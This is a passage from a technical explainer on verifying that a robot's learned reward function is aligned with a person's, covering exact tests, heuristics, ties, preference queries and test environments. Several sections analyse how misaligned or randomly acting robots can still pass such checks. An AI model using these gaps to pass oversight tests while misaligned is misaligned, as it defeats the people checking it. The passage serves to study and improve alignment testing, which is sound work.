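If the robot reports only rewards, each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. Answers for k states determine k weights as long as no state's features are a linear combination of the others'. On the island, one path square, one water square and the goal are enough, and asking about a second path square would add no information.

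Value functions give the total reward that the robot expects to collect, so the tester has to subtract what comes later to get the reward of a single state:

$$R'(s) = Q'(s, a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V'(s')$$

Here Q′(s, a) is the robot's expected total reward from taking action a in state s, V′(s′) is its expected total from the next state s′, and P is the probability of reaching s′. For the robot with a water weight of −20, the expected total is 25 for stepping from the water to the goal and 50 once it is at the goal. The difference 25 − 0.9 × 50 recovers the −20. Each reward takes one query for Q′ and up to d queries for the possible next states, so finding the k rewards the tester needs takes up to k(1 + d) queries. The coffee-cup task has four features, so if each action could lead to three states, the tester would need at most 16 queries.

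Preferences reveal the least per answer, because the tester learns only which side of a line the weights are on. But a row of the test is itself a comparison. If every action has a certain outcome, as on the island, the row for a state s says that taking action a and then following the person's policy must be worth more than taking action b and then following it. Those are two trajectories, and the tester can show both to the robot and ask which it prefers. Two questions settle the island:

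1. From the start, is it better to go around the water or through it?
2. From the bottom right square, is it better to step up to the goal or to go back one square first?

The robot must be able to answer that it has no preference. Otherwise, a robot with zero weights could toss a coin each time and have a one in four chance of passing.

If outcomes are random, a row averages over many possible trajectories, so a single pair may not reproduce it. The tester needs a set of comparisons whose inequalities together confine the weights to a region inside the polytope. The number of rows has no fixed relation to the number of features. Two rows always suffice for two features, because a wedge in the plane has two edges, but a cone in three dimensions can have any number of sides. The preference test can therefore be much longer than the others, even though on the island only reading the weights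 takes fewer queries.

Asking more comparisons than the test requires would not make the test safer, and it would make good robots fail. Larian and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all trajectories narrows down the weights more than complete knowledge of the best behaviour does. That helps a teacher who wants the robot to learn the person's exact weights, but a tester only needs the robot to act well. On the island, a tester might ask whether the robot would rather go straight through the water or take the dry route with four wasted steps. The person prefers the dry route, which scores 15.8 against −5.5 for the water. The robot with a water weight of −20 prefers the water, which it scores at 21.5 against 15.8. It would fail this question even though it is perfectly aligned, because a better option than either is always available and the robot always takes it.

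All four kinds of query depend on accurate answers and on the robot's planning being as good as its values. A robot that had the person's exact weights but looked only one step ahead would pass a check of its weights and could still misbehave. On the bottom left square, it would see a path square in both directions and might go back to the start instead of on towards the goal. A tester who can only ask the robot for its actions has to rely on heuristics that the proof doesn't cover.

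### Ties

Passing the test is sufficient for alignment but not necessary, and the gap comes from ties. Return to undiscounted weights of −1 for path and −10 for water, and suppose a robot stands at a fork with three ways on:

| Way | Worth to the person | Worth to a robot with weights (−1, −20) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 path cells | −12 | −12 |
| 2 path cells and 1 water cell | −12 | −22 |
| 13 path cells | −13 | −13 |

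The person is indifferent between the first two rows of the table and likes the 13 path cells least. The robot always takes the 12 path cells, so the person never loses anything. But the test requires every best action to beat every worse one, including the wet way against the 13 path cells. The row for that pair is (2, 1) − (13, 0) = (−11, 1), and the robot's result is 11 − 20 = −9. Because this result is negative, an aligned robot fails the test, even though it would never take either of those two ways.

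Ties can also cause the opposite error if the tester calculates the feature totals carelessly. The short proof above relied on there being a single best policy. On a modified map, the robot first chooses between a ford, with 2 path cells and 1 water cell, and a side path of 1 cell. The side path leads to a second fork, where the robot can take either 12 path cells or another 2 path cells and 1 water cell. The person values the ford at −12 and the side path at −13, so they prefer the ford. They are indifferent at the second fork, so the tester has to pick which branch to include in the side path's feature totals.

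Suppose the tester picks the wet continuation. The side path then has 3 path cells and 1 water cell, so the test's only row is (2, 1) − (3, 1) = (−1, 0). The robot with weights of (−1, −20) scores 1 on this row and passes. On the actual map, it takes the side path, because it plans to continue along the 12 path cells and so values the side path at −13 and the ford at −22. The side path is worse than the ford by 1 under the person's values, and the test misses this error. With the dry continuation, the row would have been (−11, 1), and the robot would have failed.

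The proof works again, with one more step, if the test includes the rows for every way of breaking the person's ties. The extra step is to choose, among the policies that are best for the person, the one that the robot values most. Switching to another of the person's best actions cannot improve on this policy for the robot, because the robot already values it most among those policies. The rows ensure that switching to an action that is worse for the person cannot improve on it either. The policy is therefore optimal for the robot, and any action that is worse for the person is strictly worse for the robot too. The drawbacks are that the list of rows is longer and that more aligned robots fail on a comparison they will never face.

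Ties between routes with the same feature totals are harmless. Two dry routes of equal length, for example, tie for every robot as well as for the person, so it doesn't matter which the tester uses. Ties cause problems only when different totals happen to have the same value, as when ten path cells are exactly as bad as one water cell. This may well happen when people choose round numbers for their weights, but it almost never happens when weights are drawn at random from a continuous range. Without such ties, the polytope and the aligned reward set are the same, and a robot fails only if its reward function leaves it free to do something wrong.

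A robot with that freedom may still never misuse it. If its water weight is exactly −11.26 and its program happens to break ties in favour of the dry route, it fails the test even though it is aligned by the definition, which depends only on the policy. Most people would probably want it to fail, since it behaves well only because of how its program happens to break ties.

### What the grid experiments measured

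Brown and colleagues also ran the exact test on grids. They generated 50 random environments for each setting, sampled 50 sets of reward weights for the robots, and reported perfect accuracy. They calculated accuracy as one minus the false positive rate, using only misaligned robots, so a perfect score means that no misaligned robot passed.

The lemma had already proved that no misaligned robot could pass, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program implements the mathematics correctly. A test that failed every robot would have had the same score, because the score doesn't measure how many aligned robots failed, which is the error the exact test can still make. Very few aligned robots probably failed in this experiment, since harmful ties hardly ever occur when weights are drawn at random. A person who chooses weights by hand, such as −1 and −10, can't assume that such ties will be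 as rare.

An independent reproduction adds some evidence on both errors. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) spent about two months rebuilding the method for grids, writing their own code with some help from the original repository. In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* they report high accuracy and low rates of both false positives and false negatives. This claim covers the exact test and the heuristics together, so it is weaker than the proof for the exact test but broader than the original figure. They also tried more actions, and rewards that depend non-linearly on the features. More actions only add rows to the test, but the proof doesn't cover non-linear rewards unless the tester makes each non-linear quantity its own feature.

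### A pass applies to one environment

The rows depend on the transition rules, so a robot that passes on one map may fail on another. When the dry detour on the island grows from three squares to seven, the inequality from the start changes. With p = −1 and g = 50, the threshold for the water weight drops from −11.26 to −26.30. The robot with a water weight of −20 now fails, which is the correct result because it now walks through the water.

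The tester's next step depends on the kind of access they have. If they know the robot's weights, or have worked them out from rewards or values, they can calculate the new rows and check them without asking the robot anything more. If they asked for preferences, they know only that the robot answered the old comparisons correctly, so they have to ask it about new ones.

Some environments can't test a particular weight. On an island without water, every row has a zero in the water column, so a robot passes whatever it has learned about water. Likewise, a table without a laptop can't test what the coffee-carrying robot has learned about laptops. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for learning. The trajectories possible in one environment give a set of differences in feature totals, which also includes all combinations of those differences. If a second environment has a difference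 outside that set, then some wrong weights fit every answer anyone could give in the first environment but conflict with answers in the second, and asking more questions in the first environment can't rule them out. They describe the 2021 work as "machine testing", the counterpart of machine teaching, in which a teacher picks the most informative lessons, and they apply the result to teaching.

Their remedy is to choose the environments as well as the questions. The teacher lists every inequality that any of the available environments could produce, then repeatedly adds the environment that supplies the most missing inequalities. It picks questions within the chosen environments in the same way. They tested this on sets of 50 grids, each 6 × 6, with the same reward function but different layouts, and held back 10 grids from each set. Averaged over ten repetitions, robots taught this way lost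 no reward on the held-back grids, while robots given the same number of lessons, spread at random over the environments, lost some. The held-back grids came from the same random generator as the others. This teaching method would also fail on a grid with a feature that none of the training grids had, as would a test whose inequalities came only from those grids.

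## Testing a robot whose reward function cannot be read

Many robots can't report their weights, their rewards or even a preference between two trajectories. A tester can only put such a robot in a state and see which action it takes. Brown and colleagues prove that this isn't enough for an exact test if the robot may act at random, because a misaligned robot can still pass however many actions the tester observes.

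The proof needs only one state where one action is better than the rest. A robot that takes the best action there with probability p, where p is between 0 and 1, and acts perfectly everywhere else isn't exactly aligned, because it sometimes loses the person some reward. But even if the tester asks all n questions about that state, the robot answers every one correctly with probability p^n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. The tester can't fail a robot for answering every question correctly, because a perfectly aligned robot would give the same answers.

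| Questions | Chance of passing if right half the time | Chance of passing if right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 82% |
| 100 | practically zero | 37% |

A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false positive therefore needs five questions for the robot that is right half the time and 299 for the robot that is right 99% of the time. All of these questions must also be about the state where the robot errs, which nobody knows in advance.

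Setting ε above zero helps, because the tester can then ignore very rare mistakes. Suppose a robot on the six-square island wades into the water from the start square with probability q and otherwise takes the dry route. The person loses 34.9q on average, so the robot is aligned within 1 if q is at most about 2.9%. A robot with a higher q would answer 103 questions at the start square correctly less than 5% of the time. But a robot that wades 1% of the time is aligned within 1, and it would answer all 103 correctly only 36% of the time. To make it unlikely that a misaligned robot passes or an aligned one fails, the tester has to ask more questions and allow a few wrong answers.

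Testing is easier if the robot always does the same thing in the same state. One question per state is then enough, so the test takes five questions on the island and up to 100 on a 10 × 10 grid. A robot arm has a continuum of states, so nobody can ask about them all. A shorter test has to rely on the robot being rational. If the robot chooses all its actions to maximize a single reward function, its answer in one state is evidence about what it would do in others.

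### Three ways to choose the states

Brown and colleagues tried three methods of choosing a few states in which to test the robot. Each method starts from the person's reward function, and the robot passes if it takes one of the best actions under that function in every chosen state. The researchers present all three methods as heuristics, without the guarantee of the exact test.

One method tests the robot in critical states, where the choice of action matters most. Huang and colleagues calculated these states from the robot's own values, but a tester uses the person's. With the person's values and a threshold of 10, the start square is critical, and the robot with a water weight of −10 fails there.

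Another method borrows from machine teaching. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm called set cover optimal teaching. It works as follows:

1. Work out the teacher's best policy, and the inequalities on the weights that make this policy optimal.
2. Delete the redundant inequalities by linear programming.
3. Follow the best policy from each possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each trajectory would reveal to a learner.
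4. Pick the trajectory that reveals the most, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on until no inequality is left.

A teacher shows these trajectories to a learner, whereas a tester hides the actions and asks the robot what it would do in each state. How much a trajectory tests depends heavily on where it starts. On the island, a trajectory from the bottom left square never includes the choice between wading and walking around, while the one from the start square covers both inequalities that remain after step 2.

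The remaining method uses the aligned reward polytope directly. The tester deletes the redundant inequalities, finds the state that each remaining inequality came from, and asks only about those states. This leaves two states to ask about on the larger island map that Brown and colleagues used, and also two on the six-square version, where the methods can be compared by hand.

The comparison uses two bad robots. The walking robot has weights of +6 for path squares, −50 for water and +50 for the goal. Walking forever is worth 60 to it, so it never goes to the goal, and the person loses up to 54 in value. The zero-weight robot has no preferences. We assume that a robot picks at random among actions it values equally and only considers moves that stay on the map.

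| Method | Squares the tester asks about | Walking robot passes | Zero-weight robot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states, t = 10 | start, bottom middle | 50% | 17% |
| Critical states, t = 5 | start, water, bottom middle, bottom right | 0% | 3% |
| Machine teaching | start and all of the bottom row | 0% | 4% |
| Polytope | start, bottom right | 0% | 25% |

With a threshold of t = 10, the critical states do not include the bottom right square, where the walking robot turns back instead of stepping up to the goal. On the bottom middle square, the robot is indifferent between left and right, so it gives the correct answer half the time. Lowering the threshold to 5 catches the error but adds two questions. The right threshold depends on the map, and the method does not include a way to find it.

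The polytope method does well here partly because the table assumes a good choice of square. Four squares give the inequality that keeps a robot from walking forever, but on two of them, bottom left and bottom middle, the walking robot is indifferent and could pass by luck. The zero-weight robot shows a general weakness of short tests, since each added question gives a robot that is guessing another chance to answer wrongly.

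### How a rational robot can pass and still be wrong

Besides ties, the robot's plans for later actions can cause false positives. Each row of the exact test compares two actions on the assumption that the robot will follow the person's policy afterwards. But a robot answering an action query has its own plans, which the tester doesn't see.

This example again uses undiscounted weights of −1 for each path cell and −10 for each water cell, on a map with three forks. Fork B comes immediately after fork A, and fork C is elsewhere.

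| Fork | Better for the person | Worse for the person | Better minus worse (path, water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on to fork B, then 6 path cells, worth −6 | 2 path cells and 1 water cell, worth −12 | (4, −1) |
| B | 6 path cells, worth −6 | 2 water cells, worth −20 | (6, −2) |
| C | 1 path cell, worth −1 | 3 path cells, worth −3 | (−2, 0) |

The row for fork B is twice the row for fork A plus the row for fork C, so the program deletes it as redundant. The tester then asks only about forks A and C.

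Suppose instead that a robot gives water and path the same weight, −1. At fork C it correctly takes the short way. At fork A it correctly goes on to fork B, but because it plans to wade through the two water cells there, for a total of −2 against −3 for the other way. It passes the test, then wades at fork B, and the person ends up with −20 instead of −6.

A tester who could read the weights would have caught this robot, because the row for fork A gives 4 × (−1) − (−1) = −3. The redundancy calculation is correct, but it applies to weights, and the robot's answer about fork A doesn't show that its weights satisfy that row. Either of the other methods would have worked on this map. The machine-teaching trajectory from fork A runs through fork B, so the tester would also ask about fork B. Fork B also has the largest gap between the best action and the average, so it is the first to count as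 critical.

### Length and computing cost

Critical states take the least computation to find. The tester already needs the person's best policy to know the right answers, and calculating that policy usually also gives the value of every action. Finding the critical states then takes only one subtraction per state. The method doesn't use features, so it also works unchanged when the reward function isn't a weighted sum.

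The other two methods need feature totals and a linear program for every inequality. On a 9 × 9 grid with four actions in each square, that means up to 243 small linear programs. Machine teaching also needs the trajectories and the covering step. In Brown and Niekum's experiment on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, the whole procedure took less than a second per grid on average. Each trajectory was a single state and action, and the algorithm picked 17 of these on average, so a test built from them would include questions about roughly a fifth of the squares.

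An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, used for comparison, picks the demonstrations that most reduce the volume of reward weights still possible. It has to estimate that volume by random sampling.

| Method | States and actions picked | Share of states where the learner then acts wrongly | Time per grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 19% | 2 hours 51 minutes |
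| Set cover optimal teaching | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

These figures are about teaching, but they also show that a short test can mislead. A robot tested only on the five states from the top row could answer correctly and still have a reward function that leads to the wrong action in nearly a third of the squares.

The greedy choice in set cover optimal teaching doesn't always give the shortest possible test. Brown and Niekum prove a guarantee with a factor of 1 − 1/e, which means that the trajectories picked so far always reveal at least 63% as many inequalities as the best set of the same size could. Larian and colleagues extend this algorithm to choose environments as well as questions. Their method gives priority to keeping down the number of environments, then the number of questions.

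The 2018 work incorrectly claims that a learner loses nothing by adopting any non-constant reward function under which the teacher's policy is optimal. The tie at a water weight of −11.26 is a counterexample. The aligned reward set of 2021 fixes this when the robot's weights can be read, but not when the test relies on action queries, because a robot that breaks a tie the right way during the test looks the same as one that has no tie.

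Panigrahi and Patnaik, who replicated both the exact test and the heuristics, wrote that the hard part was understanding the heuristics from earlier work and why they succeed, while programming them was comparatively simple. The fork example suggests that this is because each heuristic relies on an argument about which states are informative, and each argument has exceptions that are hard to see until someone designs a map to expose them.

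### When the person's values are implicit too

So far the tester has had a reward function to start from. Many people can't write one down, and experts often make mistakes when they do. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes how researchers found major flaws in hand-written reward functions for autonomous driving and proposed eight sanity checks for reward designers. A test built on a flawed reward function would pass robots that share the flaw.

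Brown and colleagues therefore also designed a test for a person who can only say which of two trajectories is better. The robot has to be able to answer the same kind of question. The procedure has five steps:

1. Show the person pairs of trajectories and record which one they prefer in each pair.
2. Use the answers to work out a posterior, meaning the probability of each possible list of weights given everything the person has said, and draw a sample of weights from it.
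3. Estimate from the sample how much better the preferred trajectory is in each pair, and drop the pairs where this gap is below ε.
4. Remove the redundant pairs by linear programming.
5. Put the remaining pairs to the robot, which passes if it agrees with the person on all of them.

Suppose a person has answered four questions about walking and wading. The scale of the weights is arbitrary, so the tester fixes it by setting the water weight to −1. The sampled path weights are −0.1, −0.15 and −0.2.

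| The person prefers | To | Difference (path, water) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 path cells | 2 path cells and 1 water cell | (4, −1) | 0.4 |
| 1 path cell | 3 path cells | (−2, 0) | 0.3 |
| 8 path cells | 2 path cells and 1 water cell | (6, −1) | 0.1 |
| 6 path cells | 2 water cells | (6, −2) | 1.1 |

With ε = 0.2, the test drops the third pair because the person barely cares about it. It also drops the fourth, even though that pair has the largest gap, because it is twice the first plus the second. That leaves two questions for the robot. Deletion is safe here for a robot that compares trajectories by adding up rewards, because both trajectories in a preference query are fixed from beginning to end, so the robot can't answer with a different plan in mind, as it could at fork A.

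Dropping the third pair changes which robots pass. A robot with weights of −0.2 for path and −1 for water would rather wade than walk eight cells, while the person, on average, would rather walk. This robot fails the test if the third pair is included but passes if it is dropped, and the person then loses about 0.1 each time the robot meets such a choice. That loss is below ε for a single choice, but ten such choices on one trip add up to about 1.0, so keeping the gap within ε on each question does not guarantee alignment within ε.

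The filter in step 3 also helps remove mistaken answers, which produce inequalities that point the wrong way and that good robots would then fail. If someone carelessly preferred three path cells to one, but their other answers outweighed the mistake in the posterior, the estimated gap for that pair would be −0.3, and the tester would drop it. Mistakes on close calls are harder to recognise, but the filter drops most close calls anyway because their estimated gaps are below ε.

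No such procedure can guarantee zero false positives. The exact test starts from every choice that the environment offers, while this one starts from only the pairs that someone happened to show the person. If none of those pairs involved water, a robot could pass whatever weight it gave to water. Asking the person about more pairs could reduce this risk, but *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, notes that all four forms of human judgement it covers, including the choice between two trajectories, are costly to obtain. The pipeline at least needs the person's answers only once, since a tester can put the same short list of questions to any number of robots.

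### The driving experiments

Brown and colleagues tried the pipeline in a driving simulator with continuous states, where a tester can't list every state and action. A program with known weights stood in for the person and answered the preference questions. The best tests reached 100% accuracy, and one of these consisted of only six questions for the robot. Eliciting more than 50 preferences brought little further improvement.

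How impressive this is depends on how the experimenters decided which robots were really aligned. To apply the definition of alignment within ε, they would have to work out how each robot drives and how much reward the person loses as a result, which is hard in a continuous environment. Brown and colleagues instead had the synthetic human answer more than 1,000 preference questions and labelled the robots by whether they agreed with its answers, without measuring how well they drove.

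The 100% therefore means that a handful of questions gave the same verdicts as an exam of over 1,000 questions of the same type. This is an achievement, since it shows that nearly all of the long exam was redundant, as the linear programming predicts. It is weaker evidence about driving because, as on the island, a robot may disagree with the person only about options it would never choose, such as hitting the car ahead and leaving the road. This experiment would count that robot as misaligned, and failing it would count as a correct verdict. A long exam can also miss rare disagreements. If the questions were a random sample, a robot that disagreed with the person on 0.3% of all such questions would have about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 of them without a disagreement.

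A synthetic human also answers according to the model that the pipeline assumes, as the simulated cook in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen did.

Brown and colleagues also ran a small pilot with preferences from real people, and accuracy peaked at 72%. They supplied the preferences themselves and knew how the test worked and what the features were. Because their own true weights were unknown, they decided which robots were aligned by looking at a single trajectory from each, a procedure they call unjustified.

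The 72% is hard to interpret. A single trajectory shows what a robot does in one situation, so a robot that drives badly only in heavy traffic would look fine on an open road. A perfect test would score 72% if 28% of the labels were wrong, but if all the labels were right, the test misjudged more than a quarter of the robots. The score also depends on the mix of robots. If seven in ten were misaligned, a tester could score 70% by failing every robot. The pilot shows that a person can complete the procedure, but it provides little evidence that the verdicts are correct.

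Panigrahi and Patnaik's replication doesn't help here, because they worked only with grids. The driving results and the pilot rest on the original experiments.

### Judging alignment outside the formal test

Later work judged alignment in ways that are easier to carry out on a real robot. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* discusses the 2021 test at length but evaluates its own method on physical robots by comparing paths. A person demonstrates a route, the robot drives it, and the score is the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. A small distance shows that the robot reproduced this route but not why, so it might behave quite differently on the next one. A robot that took a different route the person liked just as much would score badly. And if the person was careless about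 the laptop while demonstrating how to carry the coffee, a robot that copied the path perfectly would still get the best possible score.

Another approach is to ask people whether a machine seems to share their values. For *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 673 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 601 passed the attention and comprehension checks and completed a questionnaire. They judged scenarios that included an autonomous car and a household robot, both shown on video. In one scenario, a medical care robot enforces health goals chosen by its purchaser against the will of the person it looks after. The 2021 test doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single person with a single reward function.

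Unlike those in the driving pilot, these participants had no part in developing the method, but the questionnaire measures perceived alignment. This may differ from actual alignment, since Huang and colleagues' participants rarely noticed that critical states were missing.

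## Covering every environment with two test environments

A pass on any of these tests applies only to the environments that the tester considered. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a learned goal can fail in a new environment. A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. A mouse whose goal is the corner behaves like one whose goal is the cheese until someone moves the cheese. The researchers call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. This is the same condition as exact alignment in the 2021 test, so the corner-seeking mouse would rightly pass in every such maze, however many the tester tried.

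Observing an agent in a different maze can show what else it values. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always heads for one square in a maze. It might also value a second square a little, but an observer couldn't tell from its behavior there. In another maze, where the first square is at least 11 steps away and the second at most 4, the agent goes to the second. The observer then knows that the agent values the second square, and roughly how much.

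To test a robot across a list of environments, Brown and colleagues suggest collecting the inequalities from every environment on the list. A robot whose weights satisfy all of them is aligned in each of those environments. The list may still leave out the environment that matters. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer who never tries terrain with lava.

The second theorem in the 2021 paper shows that two test environments are enough to verify that a rational robot is aligned within ε in every environment with the same states and rewards, whatever the actions and transition rules. It assumes that the tester knows the person's reward for every state, can build any environment from those states, and can see the robot's whole policy in each. The reward function doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features.

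### Staying or gambling

The construction reuses a choice from Amin and Singh, in which the robot either stays in a state permanently or takes a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The person's rewards determine which states are best and worst, and the tester rescales those rewards to run from 0 to 1. The robot stays if its own rescaled reward for the state is above p and gambles if that reward is below p.

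Amin and Singh have to search for the subject's reward, so they need more queries for more states or greater precision. The tester already knows what the reward should be and only has to check that the robot's is neither much lower nor much higher. The permitted difference is ε(1 − γ)/2. In one environment, the tester sets p below the person's reward by this amount, and the robot must stay in every state. In the other, p is above the person's reward by the same amount, and the robot must gamble in every state. (If p would fall below 0 or rise above 1, the tester uses 0 or 1.)

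With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the tolerance is 0.5 × 0.1/2 = 0.025. The tester therefore offers a state worth 0.6 to the person at chances of 57.5% and 62.5%:

| Robot's reward for the state | At 57.5% | At 62.5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | stays | gambles | pass |
| 0.58 | stays | gambles | pass |
| 0.57 | gambles | gambles | fail |
| 0.70 | stays | stays | fail |

On the six-square island, a path square is worth 0.49 to the person, so the two tests use chances of 46.5% and 51.5%. The robot with a water weight of −20 values the same square at 0.27 on its own scale, so it gambles both times and fails, although it is perfectly aligned on the original map. It should fail, because it would do badly in some environments. For example, if a path square offered a 28% chance of the goal, the robot would take the gamble. The person would then lose 0.49 − 0.28 = 0.21 at every later step, which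 adds up to about 1.9, nearly four times ε.

### Why a pass bounds the loss

The robot might disagree with the person about which states are best and worst, in which case its gamble would mean something else. Brown and colleagues rule this out by going through three cases, but there is a shorter argument. Let B and W be the robot's rewards for the person's best and worst states, and r its reward for any other state. If the robot passes, then

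$$p_{\text{low}} B + (1 - p_{\text{low}}) W \;\le\; r \;\le\; p_{\text{high}} B + (1 - p_{\text{high}}) W$$

The right-hand side minus the left is (p_high − p_low)(B − W). This can't be negative, so B is at least as large as W. Both sides are weighted averages of B and W, so r lies between W and B. The same holds for every other state, so the best and worst states are the same for the robot and the person. Subtracting W from r and dividing by B − W puts it on the scale from 0 to 1, where it lies between p_low and p_high. So the robot's rescaled reward is within the tolerance of the person's in every state.

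A lemma bounds the value lost when two reward functions are this close. If they differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, a robot that is rational under one is aligned within ε under the other, in any environment. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the rewards differ by at most 0.025 at every step, which adds up to at most 0.025 × 10 = 0.25. If the person's best policy in some environment is worth 6 to the person, it is worth at least 5.75 to the robot. The robot chooses the policy it values most, so its choice is also worth at least 5.75 to the robot, and therefore at least 5.5 to the person.

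The tolerance has to be halved because the robot can undervalue one state and overvalue another. If the person values two states at 0.60 and 0.55 and the robot values both at 0.575, the robot may settle permanently in the worse one. The person then loses 0.05 a step, or 0.45 in total from the next step on, which is close to the limit of 0.5.

### Limits of the guarantee

In the theorem, a whole policy counts as one query, but the robot has to give an answer for every state except the best and the worst in each of the two environments. That is eight answers in total for the island and 196 for a 10 × 10 grid. The exact test for the island alone took two preference questions. A robot arm has too many states for the robot to give an answer for each one.

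The proof shows that a robot that passes the test is aligned within ε, but it doesn't show that a robot that fails is misaligned, although the theorem is worded as if it did. Some robots that fail are also aligned within ε. For example, if the robot that values the 0.6 state at 0.57 agrees with the person about everything else, undervaluing that one state by 0.03 can't lose the person more than 0.3 in any environment with γ = 0.9. The robot still fails a test that is meant to allow a loss of 0.5. The test also can't verify exact alignment, because with ε = 0 the two environments are identical and a robot with the person's exact rewards would be indifferent in every state.

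The theorem is also stated for environments with different discount factors, but the tolerance depends on γ. A test built for γ = 0.9 covers every lower discount factor, because later errors then count for less. At γ = 0.99, the same tolerance permits a loss of 5. To keep the loss within 0.5, the tester would have to offer the 0.6 state at 59.75% and 60.25%. The increase matters less if the tester cares about the loss as a share of the largest possible total, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, because that share is 5% in both cases.

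The test can pass a robot with the wrong objective when a task can end. Suppose a robot's rewards on the island are all 51 higher than the person's: 1 for water, 50 for path and 101 for the goal. Rescaling them gives exactly the person's values, so the robot passes. But reaching the goal ends the task on the island, and this robot would rather walk the path forever, for a total of 500, than collect 101 and stop. The tester can avoid this error by treating "finished" as a separate state with a reward of zero.

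A robot that values all states equally can also pass. For this robot B − W is zero, so the rescaling step divides by zero and the proof fails. The robot is indifferent to every gamble, so it passes if it breaks each tie the right way. If it broke ties by tossing a coin, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing on the island. Amin and Singh explicitly exclude such agents from their theorem, but Brown and colleagues do not.

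Ties can also make a perfect robot fail. On a map with two water squares, the gamble offered on one of them at p = 0 always leads to the other, which is equally bad. Letting the robot report ties solves both problems. The tester would accept a tie as a correct answer but fail a robot that reported only ties.

The rationality assumption is also stronger here than in the single-environment test. The robot must act optimally under transition rules it has never encountered, and it must know the probabilities precisely enough to tell 57.5% from 62.5%. A robot that plans could do this if the tester gave it the new rules. A robot that runs a policy trained in one environment would probably keep acting as it did there, so the tester would learn little about its rewards from its answers. Such environments can also exist only in simulation, because nobody can build a real table that moves a cup of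 coffee to the best possible place 57.5% of the time and to the worst place otherwise.

Less extreme environments may be enough if the robot is noisily rational. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that such an agent's policies in two environments typically determine its reward function up to an added constant, if the transition rules or discount factors differ suitably. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition that the two environments must meet. A tester could compare the recovered rewards with the person's, though the lemma would then need an allowance for the robot's random mistakes. The tester would also need the exact probability of every action in every state, which a few observations cannot provide.

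### Building environments in simulators

A simulator removes the physical obstacle, because a programmer can give a simulated grid any transition rules. Even so, Brown and colleagues report no experiment with the two-environment test, and nobody seems to have published a trial of it since. Researchers have built many simulated environments for related purposes, and their results suggest that part of the idea would still apply, namely that a tester should choose environments in which a wrong reward function would change the robot's behaviour.

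*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) did this for learning. Its program can add and move obstacles in a maze with three goal squares and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so the program never learns about the other two. When it chose mazes where its current estimate was likely to do badly, it located all three goals in three rounds. Randomly placed obstacles didn't reveal all three, and some of the random mazes were impossible to solve. The advantage was less consistent in simulations of moving bodies with altered gravity and body features. In new versions of these simulations, chosen environments clearly beat random ones for only one of the three bodies.

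He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, come closer to testing. Their program looks for driving scenes that would reveal the most about what a designer really wants. The designer watches how the car behaves there under the current reward function, then revises it. They tried this with 14 robotics experts from their institution. The resulting reward functions led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those revised using scenes chosen at random or by how crowded they were. Some revealing scenes looked easy, including a road with only two other vehicles, where the car crashed into one of them. He and Dragan acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of finding such scenes.

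Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program that searches for mazes in which the mouse earns much less than it could. They used the search for training, but a tester could use the same kind of search to look for counterexamples, because this shortfall is the quantity that ε limits in the definition of alignment. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, ordinary training still produced mice that went to the corner, while training with the search produced mice that went for the cheese. When such mazes were rarer, some versions of the search failed to find enough of them. A tester who found no counterexample would therefore have some evidence of alignment, but not proof.

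For robots that rely on cameras, video models can now generate the test scenes. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) edited images of a robot's workspace to add new objects, then used a video model to predict what the robot would see as it moved. When checked against more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked eight versions of the robot's policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. In one edited scene, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but went for a banana. The video can't show whether the robot had the wrong goal or just failed to recognise the brush.

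Most such evaluations measure whether the robot completes its task. *No Free Checker* describes how simulator benchmarks often apply a true-or-false check to the final state. The coffee-carrying arm would pass such a check if it delivered the cup, however close it came to the laptop. The simulators can also be wrong in unfamiliar settings. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that policy scores in generated construction sites and aircraft cabins had a correlation of 0.97 with an existing leaderboard of real-world results. The ranking therefore stayed much the same, but the researchers had no large set of real trials in those places to check the predictions against. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The stay-or-gamble environments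 would be especially hard to present in a simulator of this kind, because a robot that sees only images can't tell that an action has a 57.5% chance of leading to the best state.

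## Comparing reward functions by distance and by explanation

One way to check a learned reward function is to train a robot on it and watch what the robot does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that it can mislead. A good reward function looks bad if the training fails, and a bad one can look good until the environment changes, as with the island robot that learned a reward of −20 for water.

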